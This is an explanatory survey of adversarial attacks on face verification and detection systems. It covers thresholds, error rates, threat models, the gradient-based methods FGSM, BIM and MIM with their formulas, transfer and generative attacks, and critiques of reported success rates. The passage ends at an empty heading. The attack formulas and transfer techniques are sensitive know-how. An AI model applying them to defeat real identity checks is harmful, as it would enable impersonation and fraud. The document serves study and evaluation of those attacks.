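# Attacks on face verification and face detection: which attackers have been studied and what they achieved

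## How does a face recognition system reach a decision?

Face recognition software identifies a person from an image of their face. People use it to unlock phones, banks use it to open accounts for customers they never meet, and US agencies use it to check travellers' identities at airports. In early work in the 1960s, Woody Bledsoe, Helen Chan Wolf and Charles Bisson had an operator mark the pupils, the corners of the eyes and other features on each photograph by hand, so that a computer could compare the distances between them. Neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of examples, now find and measure the features.

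An attack on a face recognition system is an attempt to make it reach a wrong decision. Some attackers want to pass as another person, while others want to go unrecognised or keep the software from finding a face in the picture. Researchers also classify attackers by what they know about the system and which parts of it they control. The system reaches its decision in several steps, and interfering with any of them can change the result.

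Face recognition covers two tasks. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as checking whether the person holding a phone is its owner. Identification is a one-to-many comparison that looks for the person in a stored gallery, if any, to whom a face belongs. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) makes the same distinction. Everyday usage is looser, and *AuraMask* (2026), a paper on photo filters that disrupt face verification, notes that "facial recognition" can also mean any single step of the process, or even software that guesses a person's emotions.

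Both tasks begin with enrolment, when the system processes a reference image of a person and stores the result. To authenticate the person later, the system processes a new camera image in the same way and compares the result with the stored one. Some systems keep several references per person. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026) describes a system that locks a device when its confidence in the user's identity falls too low. It compares every new camera frame with all the enrolled images and combines the scores, so that one badly lit reference affects the result less. An attacker can try to corrupt either the new image or the stored reference.

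### From photograph to embedding

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, built 20 complete systems by combining two face detectors, two spoof checks and five feature extractors. They also give the input and output sizes of each step, so a reader can follow a single image through the whole system.

The face detector first takes an image of 640 by 640 pixels and outputs a box and a set of landmarks for each face it finds. Four numbers give the position of one corner of the box, its width and its height. Ten more give the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the landmarks, which are both eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth. If the detector finds no face, the process stops. If it finds several, the system needs a rule for choosing one. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms*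 uses the largest, on the assumption that it belongs to whoever is using the device.

The next step, alignment, needs no neural network. The system cuts out the face and then rotates, scales and shifts it until the eyes sit at fixed positions. In a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, Le Roux and colleagues put one eye 34 pixels from the left edge and the other 78, both 38 pixels from the top. This makes tilted heads upright and gives near and distant faces the same size. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential model from Google, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors. Alignment depends entirely on the landmarks, so if the detector misplaces them, the result is a crooked face unlike those the later networks were trained on.

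The system then passes the aligned face, in a larger crop of 224 by 224 pixels, to the spoof check, a network that tries to tell a living person in front of the camera from a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. The network outputs one score for "live" and one for "spoof", and the system rejects the image if the spoof score is higher. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for logging in to online government services, require such a check wherever a face serves as proof of identity. The spoof checks in Le Roux and colleagues' systems accepted 89.8% of unaltered images of live faces on average, so about one in ten real faces never reached the comparison.

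A crop that passes goes to the feature extractor, which turns its 112 by 112 pixels into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that engineers also call a template. Training has adjusted the network so that two photographs of the same person yield similar lists and photographs of different people yield dissimilar ones. No single number represents a feature such as the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) describes how a surveillance picture of about 2 million pixel values is reduced to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, and finally to one similarity score. An embedding takes up only about 2 kilobytes, according to *City Sentinel* (2026), a description of a camera surveillance system, so an operator can hold thousands of them in memory.

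### Comparing two embeddings

An embedding is easiest to picture as an arrow that starts at the origin of a space with 512 dimensions. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two embeddings are, is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

similarity(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The value is −1 when the arrows point in opposite directions, 0 when they are at right angles, and 1 when they point the same way. Most modern systems first scale every embedding to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the similarity equals the dot product.

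Two numbers per embedding are enough to show the rule at work. Suppose that Anna's stored embedding is (0.6, 0.8), that a new photograph of Anna gives (0.8, 0.6), and that a photograph of a stranger gives (1, 0). Each has length 1; for the first, 0.6² + 0.8² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The similarities to the stored embedding are:

- Anna's new photograph: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- the stranger's photograph: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

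The system treats two embeddings as belonging to the same person if their similarity reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, it accepts Anna and rejects the stranger. Because the decision depends only on this score, an attacker who can alter the stranger's photograph until it scores 0.70 is accepted as Anna, even if the altered picture looks nothing like her.

Some papers write the same rule using distance. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so Anna's new photograph is at a distance of 0.04, and the system accepts anything at 0.30 or less. Commercial services often show customers neither the similarity nor the distance. Amazon's Rekognition, for example, returns a confidence score between 0 and 100. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula behind such scores is not public. Amazon advises law enforcement to require a score of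 99 or more.

### Two error rates and one threshold

In practice, scores for images of the same person overlap with scores for images of different people, because a person ages, turns away or stands in bad light, and unrelated people sometimes look alike. Two rates measure the resulting mistakes. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

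In an invented example, ten same-person pairs score 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.55. Ten pairs of different people score 0.72, 0.60, 0.52, 0.41, 0.33, 0.28, 0.21, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.02.

| Threshold | Different people accepted (FMR) | Same person rejected (FNMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 0.70 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.80 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

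Raising the threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so the false match rate falls or stays the same, and the false non-match rate rises or stays the same. Only a better feature extractor or better photographs can improve both rates at once.

Operators choose the threshold, and their choices vary widely. The *City Sentinel* system reports a match above 0.35, while the one in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people in crowds, requires 0.72. Both use extractors from the ArcFace family, but the system with the higher threshold isn't necessarily stricter, because separately trained extractors can spread their scores differently. The false match rate allows systems to be compared, but measuring it takes a great many comparisons. Drishti's developers chose their threshold using 200 pairs of images, too few to reveal an error that happens once in 10,000 comparisons.

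NIST allows a false match rate of at most one in 10,000 for each demographic group, with one fixed threshold for all groups, and recommends a false non-match rate under 5%. The limit on false matches is stricter because a rejected owner can usually try again or log in some other way. The benchmark in research on high-security uses is a false match rate of one in a million, and Kim and colleagues observe that settings this strict often turn away more legitimate users. The rejection rate can still be low. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports results from NIST's continuing public test of verification algorithms, which had more than 350 entries by March 2026. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs rejected about 11 of every 1,000 genuine pairs (a false non-match rate of 0.0108) when set to accept about one in a million false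 pairs.

Academic test systems can be far more lenient. The systems in Le Roux and colleagues' study wrongly matched 5.0% of pairs of different people on average before any tampering, which is 500 times NIST's limit. An attack's success rate therefore has to be read alongside the system's threshold. For a given set of altered images, a higher threshold can only reduce the number that pass as somebody else. But it helps an attacker who wants to avoid a match with their own stored photograph, because a stricter system rejects genuine pairs more readily.

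Identification creates more chances for error than verification because it compares a face with every embedding in a gallery. The gallery in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* holds up to 50,000 embeddings. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, searching a gallery of that size for someone who is not in it would return five wrong matches on average. At a rate of one in a million, about one such search in twenty would return a wrong match.

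None of these rates measures how well a system resists attack. Testers measure the false match rate with what the standards call zero-effort impostors, people who present their own faces and do nothing to resemble anyone else. Even a false match rate of one in a million therefore does not limit how often a deliberate impostor can succeed. NIST's guidelines accept biometrics only in combination with a physical device that the user holds, partly because the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks".

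### Faces the model has never seen

A company that sells a feature extractor cannot know who will enrol with its customers, so the people the system compares are usually entirely different from the people in its training data. Researchers call this situation open-set. In the closed-set case, the training data includes everyone the model will ever have to recognise. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) explains why the two cases need different methods. Closed-set recognition is ordinary classification, in which the model picks the most likely name from a fixed list. In the open-set case the right name is not on the list, so the model outputs an embedding, which can be compared with the embedding of any other face. Ideally, the embeddings of the two least similar photographs of one person would still be closer together than those of the two most similar photographs of different people,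 so a threshold could separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs without error. Liu and colleagues consider this hard to achieve, given how much one face varies and how alike two faces can be.

Engineers nevertheless train most extractors as classifiers. In *ArcFace*, the work behind the family of extractors mentioned above, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained on up to 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. During training, a final layer holds one direction in the 512-dimensional space for each person, and the network learns to place every image close to the direction for the person it shows. Before scoring an image, the method widens the angle to the correct direction by 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, so the network has to bring images of the same person much closer together than correct classification alone would require. Over the course of training, the angle between an image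 and the correct direction falls from around 90 degrees to around 30. Deng and colleagues then discarded the final layer, including its list of people, and kept the part that produces embeddings. For the tests, they removed anyone who also appeared in the training data.

*Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and Rudd, 2017) uses "open-set" in a second sense, to mean identification in which the person in front of the camera may not be in the gallery, the set of people enrolled with that system. The first sense, which concerns who was in the training data, is the one that matters for judging the older literature on attacks.

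Much of that literature tested closed-set classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of names. Le Roux and colleagues criticise most earlier studies of backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) for using such classifiers and testing them apart from the rest of a recognition system. To fool a closed-set classifier, an attacker only needs to make one name on the list score higher than the others, and can exploit the victim's photographs in the training data. To fool a verification system, the attacker has to bring an embedding within the threshold of a stored one, which often belongs to someone who enrolled long after training ended. An attack's success rate against a closed-set classifier is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against a verification system.

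An attacker who knows the weights of a classifier or feature extractor can compute the gradient of its output score. The gradient has one number for every pixel value in the input image, which is how fast the score would rise or fall if that value changed slightly. The attacker can use it to change thousands of pixels at once, each by too little for a person to notice, so that together the changes move the score as far as possible.

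## What do researchers assume an attacker wants, knows and controls?

Commercial operators rarely publish their models' weights, so most real attackers could not compute that gradient for their target system. Researchers who study attacks therefore have to state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system, which part of it the attacker can reach, and what limits apply. An attack that succeeds under one threat model can be useless under another. For example, an attack that requires editing an uploaded photograph pixel by pixel cannot be applied to the attacker's own face at an airport camera.

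### Goals

Most of the literature concerns two goals. In dodging, the attacker alters an image of their own face so that it no longer matches their stored reference. In impersonation, the attacker makes an image match somebody else's reference. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a software library for testing face recognition models, wrote both as optimisation problems:

- dodging: find the x′ that maximises D(x′, r), while ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε
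- impersonation: find the x′ that minimises D(x′, r), while ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original photograph, x′ the altered one, r the reference image (the attacker's own in dodging, the victim's in impersonation) and D the distance between two embeddings. The number ε limits the size of the change. Under the widely used ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

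Yang and colleagues measured the smallest change that fooled each of 15 models in white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the model. With the strongest attack they tried, the median change was smaller for impersonation than for dodging in 14 of the 15. They nonetheless considered impersonation the harder goal, which fits intuition, since an impersonator has to land near one particular point in the embedding space and a dodger can end up almost anywhere. The thresholds probably explain the measurements. Yang and colleagues used whichever threshold gave the best accuracy on a standard set of photographs, and for one ArcFace model it corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.28. An impersonator who starts near 0 then doesn't have to raise the similarity much.

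The other two goals are hiding a face and planting a backdoor, and neither is defined by a comparison of embeddings. An attacker who hides a face stops the detector from finding it. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears, and attackers usually plant the backdoor to dodge or impersonate later. An attacker can also combine goals, as in DodgePersonation, where one image has to match some people and not others.

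### Knowledge, access and limits

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and sometimes the defence. *StyleAT* (2026), which proposes a defence, distinguishes three attackers: one with access to both the model and the defence, a "grey-box" attacker who has only the undefended model, and a black-box attacker who has neither and works on a surrogate model. It also fixes the operating point (a false match rate below a target such as 1%) and restricts the attacker to digital images.

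Attackers described as "black-box" have very different amounts of information. The attacker in *LBFTI* (2026) has a stolen embedding and can get the embedding of any image they submit. Other attackers see only a similarity score. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026), the attacker learns only whether the system accepts, has few tries, and knows neither the system nor the enrolled person. A transfer attacker may have no contact with the target until the final attempt.

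An attacker's knowledge can extend beyond the model. *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (2024) ranks four items from hardest to easiest to obtain: the database of enrolled embeddings, the defence, the model and a photograph of the victim. It ranks the model as easier to obtain than the defence because many services use public pretrained models, whereas defences are more often custom-built.

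In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) distinguishes control over the training data, the model, the source code and the test-time input from permission to submit queries. Backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the taxonomy that needs control of both training and test data, because the attacker must plant a trigger in the training data and present it at test time.

Biometric standards also distinguish attacks at the camera from attacks that bypass it. BSI's *Information technology biometric presentation attack detection testing and reporting* covers only attacks at the capture device, such as a mask held up to the lens. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* describes a separate document on data that an attacker feeds directly into the system during enrolment or verification. A system's test results against attacks at the camera are therefore weak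 evidence of how well it resists injected data.

Finally, researchers assume limits on the attacker, usually on how visible the change can be or how many attempts are allowed. Effort also matters, because making a new pattern for every photograph takes more work than reusing one. The table gives the usual assumptions for each family of attack, though individual papers depart from them.

| Family of attack | Goal | Knowledge | Point of access | Main limit |
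|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box pixel changes | Dodging or impersonation | Weights | Digital input | Size of the change |
| Transfer attacks | Dodging or impersonation | A surrogate model | Digital input | Size of the change |
| Glasses, stickers and face masks | Dodging or impersonation | Weights or a surrogate | Camera scene | Area of the face, print quality |
| Score-based attacks | Impersonation | Similarity scores | Digital input | Number of queries |
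| Master faces (one face that matches many people) | Impersonation | Accept or reject | Digital input | Number of attempts |
| Template inversion (rebuilding a face from its embedding) | Impersonation | A stolen embedding | Digital input | Getting hold of the embedding |
| Attacks on the detector | Hiding | Detector weights or a surrogate | Camera scene or digital input | Size and visibility of the pattern |
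| Backdoors through poisoned data | Planting a backdoor | Part of the training data | Training data, then camera scene or digital input | Share of altered examples |
| Backdoors in a supplied model | Planting a backdoor | Weights | Model supply, then camera scene or digital input | Normal accuracy has to survive |
| Attacks through stored images | Impersonation or dodging | Varies | Enrolment | Checks on the submitted photograph |

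### One word, several attacks

The literature uses these terms inconsistently, especially "evasion". In NIST's taxonomy it means any attack that alters the input to a finished model. Kilany and Mahfouz use it in the same way and contrast it with poisoning. But NIST's face-testing programme contrasts it with impersonation and uses it only for trying not to look like oneself. The spoof-detection tests in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) follow this narrower sense. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) uses a third meaning, with an "evasion success rate" that measures how often the system accepts an attacked face as a new identity. The broad sense is the most useful, and it covers dodging, impersonation and hiding.

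Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation". This is unrelated to "obfuscated gradients", a term used more widely in machine learning security for defences that look strong only because they make the gradient hard to use. The text of a presentation-attack standard on nlfnorm.cz instead uses the terms "biometric impostor" and "biometric concealer". According to that text, an impostor typically has to pass the spoof check, the quality checks and the comparison, while a concealer does not need to match anyone.

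"Untargeted" and "targeted" usually mean dodging and impersonation, respectively. An untargeted attack on a closed-set classifier has to make it return some other person's name, while one on a verification system only has to make it return "no match".

### FACESEC: varying one assumption at a time

In *FACESEC* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues attacked the same systems repeatedly while varying four parts of the threat model: the type of change, the attacker's knowledge, the attacker's goal, and whether the attacker made a new pattern for each photograph or used one for several.

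Tong and colleagues tested four types of change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the gradient in many small steps and spreads a faint change, capped at 8/255, over the whole image. The other three allow changes of any strength but confine them to a spectacle frame, to stickers on the forehead and cheeks, or to a face mask with a coarse 16 by 8 grid of colours. These items were added to digital images, not printed and worn, which gives the attacker more freedom than a real camera would.

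The five systems were VGGFace, FaceNet and three ArcFace extractors of increasing depth (ArcFace18, ArcFace50 and ArcFace101). Each had a closed-set version with 100 names and an open-set version set to a false match rate of one in 1,000. Attackers who did not know the architecture used a combination of the other four as their surrogate. These are the average success rates for dodging across the five closed-set systems, calculated from the published results:

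| Type of change | Knows neither | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Spectacle frame | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |

Knowing the architecture raised the average success rate by between 16 and 44 percentage points, while knowing the training data raised it by at most about 8. Success varied widely between networks. When the attacker knew only the architecture, stickers worked in 92% of cases against FaceNet but in 8% against ArcFace101.

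The experiments may exaggerate how much it helps an attacker to know the target's architecture, because Tong and colleagues made each closed-set system by retraining a public extractor. If they made the surrogates in the same way, an attacker who "knew the architecture" also started from the target's pretrained weights, which would make the two models more alike than a shared architecture alone would. This objection applies less to an open-set test in the appendices of *FACESEC*, where PGD attacks built on a FaceNet trained on different data succeeded against the original FaceNet 94% of the time. Attacks between ArcFace models that shared training data but differed in depth succeeded only around 50% of the time. These results support the finding that knowing the architecture is valuable, though the support rests largely on one pair of models.

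Tong and colleagues also concluded that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. For an attacker with no knowledge who wants to dodge, the results for worn items support this, but those for PGD do not. Stickers succeeded in 56% of cases against the open-set VGGFace and 5% against the closed-set version. PGD succeeded less often against the open-set versions, with 26% rather than 40% on VGGFace and 55% rather than 83% on FaceNet. The closed-set and open-set rates also come from different photographs and measure different events. The closed-set rate counts changed names, while the open-set rate counts similarities that drop below a threshold, which is strict enough to make dodging easier.

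Impersonation appears to be much less of a threat. Without knowledge of the target, attackers using worn items succeeded in at most 2% of cases against closed-set systems and in fewer than 10% of cases in most open-set tests. The claim that open-set systems are more vulnerable therefore applies mainly to dodging, and it does not show that a stranger can easily unlock someone else's account.

Most attacks on the closed-set systems succeeded less often when the attacker had to use the same pattern on 20 photographs, even with full knowledge of the system. Against the closed-set ArcFace101, success fell to 3% for PGD and 0% for stickers, but face masks still worked 67% of the time. The attacks worked much more often against the open-set ArcFace101, where PGD succeeded 41% of the time, stickers 97% and masks 100%. Tong and colleagues also retrained the closed-set systems on images with adversarial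 rectangles pasted over the face, a defence that had worked against spectacle frames. Face masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five retrained systems.

The models in *FACESEC* are now old, but later work still finds that related architectures share weaknesses. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024), six attack methods built on a network called IR152 succeeded in 39% to 62% of cases against the related IRSE50, but in only 14% to 28% against FaceNet.

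Some of the apparent difference between architectures may come from image resizing. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026), FaceNet takes images of 160 by 160 pixels, while the other three models tested take 112 by 112. A fine-grained pattern tuned to one size loses much of its effect when the software resizes the photograph to the other. Making the pattern smoother raised the attack's success rate against FaceNet from 47.0% to 70.7%.

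### How to read a success rate

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines the attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of adversarial examples. The formula doesn't specify what counts as a success, which for verification depends first of all on the threshold.

Kim and colleagues re-ran an earlier attack, which reconstructs a face from 100 similarity scores, against Amazon's Rekognition. The service accepted 21.13% of the reconstructed faces as the victim at Amazon's default threshold of 80, 9.27% at 90, and 0.33% at 99. The threat from this attack therefore ranges from serious to negligible, depending on the threshold the customer chooses. But a threshold of 99 is not necessarily safe, since their improved attack had a 92.8% success rate there with the same number of scores.

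The number of queries an attacker can make matters as much. The improved attack's success rate was close to 100% after 60 queries at thresholds of 80 and 90. At a threshold of 99, it stayed low until about 50 queries and then rose sharply. Kim and colleagues also tested three older attacks that normally use thousands of queries. When limited to 100 queries, these had a success rate of only about 1%, even at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

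Success rates also depend on the target model. *Adv-TGD* (2026) lists results for an older impersonation method, TI-DIM, which succeeded against IRSE50 in 63.91% of cases and against FaceNet in 14.28% on the same set of photographs. It also reports that unaltered images passed 13.60% of the time for one combination of model and photographs, so most of a reported 20% success rate there would be due to the lenient system rather than the attack.

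Some papers define success differently. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* counts an attack on a person as successful if the system's false non-match rate for that person rises at all, so an increase from 1% to 2% counts the same as an increase from 1% to 100%.

Even when a paper states its threshold, that threshold may not give the intended false match rate. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined 13 methods for protecting photographs from face recognition and found that ten used the same four thresholds, one for each test model. These were supposed to give a false match rate of 1%, but they gave between 2.3% and 5.4% on whole photographs, which many of the evaluations used in place of aligned faces. A threshold that is too low makes impersonation look easier and dodging look harder than they are. With corrected thresholds, the success rate of one makeup-based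 impersonation method fell from 30.2% to 14.1%.

Omitting the alignment step distorts dodging results in the opposite direction. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran photographs altered by a standard attack, with no further changes, through face detection and alignment, as a deployed system would. Dodging success fell from 54.8% to 24.4%, even though they counted every photograph in which the detector found no face as a success.

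## How can a barely visible change to a photograph alter a verification decision?

The easiest attacker to analyse knows the feature extractor's weights and can give it an aligned face directly, so cropping and resizing don't interfere. This attacker chooses which of the photograph's colour values to raise or lower slightly. The score s(x′) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered image x′ and the reference image. A dodger looks for the x′ that minimises s(x′), and an impersonator looks for the one that maximises it, while no colour value moves more than ε from the original photograph x. This is the same problem as the earlier one stated in terms of distance, because Yang and colleagues use the squared distance between embeddings of length 1, which equals 2 − 2s.

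An impersonator's altered photograph can match the victim and still match the impersonator, so *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) measures the success rate of impersonation (matching the victim) separately from that of dodging (no longer matching oneself).

### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) gives an approximate solution in a single step. For impersonation, the formula is:

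x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x))

Here ∇ₓ s(x) is the gradient of the similarity. The sign function reduces each number in the gradient to +1 or −1, and multiplying by ε moves every pixel value by the full amount allowed. A dodger subtracts the term instead of adding it. The sizes of the gradient's numbers don't matter because the limit applies to each pixel value separately. Changing one value less doesn't allow the attacker to change another more, so the best first-order choice is to change every value as much as the limit allows.

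The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ s(xₜ)))

Here t counts the steps and α is the size of each step. The clip function brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original photograph back to that limit. PGD, the method behind the whole-image attacks in *FACESEC*, usually adds a random starting point. Yang and colleagues found that PGD performs much like BIM.

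A third version, the momentum iterative method (MIM), replaces the latest gradient with a running total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ s(xₜ) / ‖∇ₓ s(xₜ)‖₁

The division scales each new gradient so that its absolute values add up to 1, and μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep. The attacker then steps in the direction sign(gₜ₊₁). Directions that recur from step to step build up, while those that keep reversing cancel out. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) ran this method for 100 steps in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. Each step changed a colour value by 0.12 of a brightness level, and the total change was limited to 8 levels out of 255.

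### Why tiny changes add up

An aligned face of 112 by 112 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 37,632 in all. Suppose that the attacker may change each by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the gradient has an average absolute value of 0.0005 (a figure invented for illustration). The single-step method then changes the similarity by about:

37,632 × 8/255 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.59

Changing one colour value shifts the similarity by only about 0.000016, but the attacker chooses the sign of every change so that all the shifts are in the same direction. The similarity between two strangers would rise from 0.05 to 0.64, far above the threshold of about 0.28 that Yang and colleagues used for one ArcFace model. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every gradient value had the same size, the noise would typically shift the similarity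 by about 0.003. A system that tolerates grainy images can therefore still fail against a deliberate pattern that looks no worse.

The calculation is a linear approximation, which assumes that the gradient stays the same while the picture changes. This assumption soon fails. For example, a pair that started at a similarity of 0.60 would end at 1.19, above the maximum of 1. As the input changes, some of the network's units switch on and others switch off, so a direction that raised the similarity at first may later lower it. An attacker can correct for this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. The approximation also ignores the limits of the colour scale, so it doesn't account for the fact that a value of 250 can rise only to 255.

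Following the gradient fails for a dodger, an attacker who wants to avoid being matched, if the reference is the original photograph. The similarity between the picture and the reference starts at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so the attacker first has to change the picture at random to get a gradient to follow.

Iterated attacks can still shift the similarity by more than the example suggests. Croft and colleagues compared altered photographs with the originals, again with a limit of 8 levels. The average similarity fell from 1 to −0.16 with MIM and to −0.58 with LowKey, a method designed to protect photographs on social media.

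Limits on pixel changes are only a rough guide to whether people will notice them. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the size of a change in decibels, with higher values for smaller changes. Shifting every colour value by 8 levels gives about 30 decibels. Huang et al. (2025), in *AdvFaceGAN*, cite 30 decibels as the level above which people struggle to see a difference, but they describe the noise from FGSM and MIM as easy to notice in their own examples, which measured about 32.

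### Why changes transfer to an unseen model

An attacker without the target's weights can make the same calculation on a surrogate model and submit the resulting picture to the target. Models trained for the same task on similar photographs probably rely on many of the same facial features, so their gradients should agree more often than chance. Under the linear approximation, if the two models' gradients have the same sign for 70% of the colour values and similar sizes throughout, the target's similarity would shift by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the full amount, or about 0.24 in the worked example. For comparison, MobileFace, a small feature extractor in Huang et al.'s tests, has a similarity threshold of only 0.211 at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

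Models also differ, so an attack that fits the surrogate too closely can fail on others. Huang et al. tested the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change that succeeds. It fooled all three surrogates every time, but succeeded in only 7% to 9% of cases against three unseen models. Against the same unseen models, MIM, which made much larger changes, succeeded in 80% to 98% of cases, and single-step FGSM in 41% to 65%. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) notes that transfer attacks tend to succeed less often than attacks that repeatedly query the target.

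An attacker can improve transfer by varying the input during the attack, either by randomly resizing and padding the picture before computing each gradient or by averaging the gradients from several scaled copies. A pattern that works on all these versions depends less on how the surrogate processes any one of them. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) instead adds noise that makes the surrogate use more of the face than the features it normally relies on most.

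Croft and colleagues showed that an attack's success can depend heavily on the processing before the feature extractor. They used the same ArcFace model for the attack and the target system, and changed only the face detector that determined the crop. Dodging succeeded almost every time when the detectors matched, but in as few as 22% of cases when they differed, at a false match rate of 5%. Success changed little when different detectors produced similar crops, or when the image was shrunk by a different method.

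Noise can also move the crop when the attacker and target use the same detector. After the detector processed the altered photographs again, LowKey's average similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30, making it less effective for a dodger. Using randomly chosen detectors and resizing methods during the attack raised LowKey's success rate from 66% to 90% in one case where the attacker's and target's setups differed. But the random choice could include the target's detector, so this doesn't show that the method works against a detector the attacker has never tried.

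The attacker can also vary the surrogate. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* trains one network from existing weights and another from random ones, saves copies at different stages of training, and attacks the copies together. The idea is that adjusting a picture against varied networks should make it work better on new networks, just as training a network on varied photographs makes it work better on new photographs.

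Combining independently built models serves the same purpose. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *DiffAttack*, include this term in the quantity their impersonation attack minimises:

L = (1/K) · Σₖ max(0, τₖ − sₖ(x′))

K is the number of surrogates, τₖ is the threshold of surrogate k, and sₖ(x′) is the similarity that surrogate k computes between the altered image and the victim. Once a surrogate accepts the altered image as the victim, its term in the sum falls to zero, so the attack concentrates on the surrogates that still reject the image.

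Huang et al. measured the benefit by attacking MobileFace with progressively larger groups of surrogates. The success rate was 69.5% with FaceNet alone, 91.4% after adding three models, and 91.8% after adding two further architectures. They attribute the large improvement to the different loss functions (the formulas that score a model's errors during training) used for the three added models. But those models also had a different architecture from FaceNet, and the number of surrogates rose from one to four, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Using a single surrogate was also a weakness in *AuraMask*, where filters trained against ArcFace alone generally disrupted only ArcFace.

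### Changing the face instead of the pixels

Newer attacks often use a generative model, which produces realistic images from a compact list of numbers called a latent code. The attacker finds a code that reproduces the photograph, then changes the code instead of the pixels, which can alter age, pose or lighting. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes a general move from pixel noise towards more natural and transferable changes of this kind.

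*StyleAT* introduces BoundStyle, a dodging attack that uses the image generator StyleGAN3. If l is the photograph's latent code and G is the generator, the attack looks for a change δ to the code that minimises s(G(l + δ)), while ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β. The limit β restricts the overall size of the change to the code but does not directly restrict the change to any pixel.

*StyleAT* also defines a transfer score, the average ratio of the success rate on unseen models to the success rate on the model attacked. A score of 1 means that the attack works as well on unseen models, on average, as on the model attacked. BoundStyle scored 0.76 and 0.86 on two sets of photographs, while DiffPrivate, an attack based on a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into an image), scored 0.43 and 0.68. Using a generative model therefore does not guarantee good transfer. *StyleAT* found that DiffPrivate also adds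 faint pixel noise, and that common noise filters weaken DiffPrivate much more than they weaken BoundStyle.

A picture can also look realistic after a large change. At BoundStyle's highest setting, white-box attacks reduced the share of genuine pairs accepted from over 97% to averages of 46% and 37% on the two sets. But people also became much worse at recognising the person at that setting, so some of those rejections occurred because the face looked different. At the lowest setting, the seven models still accepted 90% to 95% of genuine pairs on the first set.

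### Success rates in recent tests

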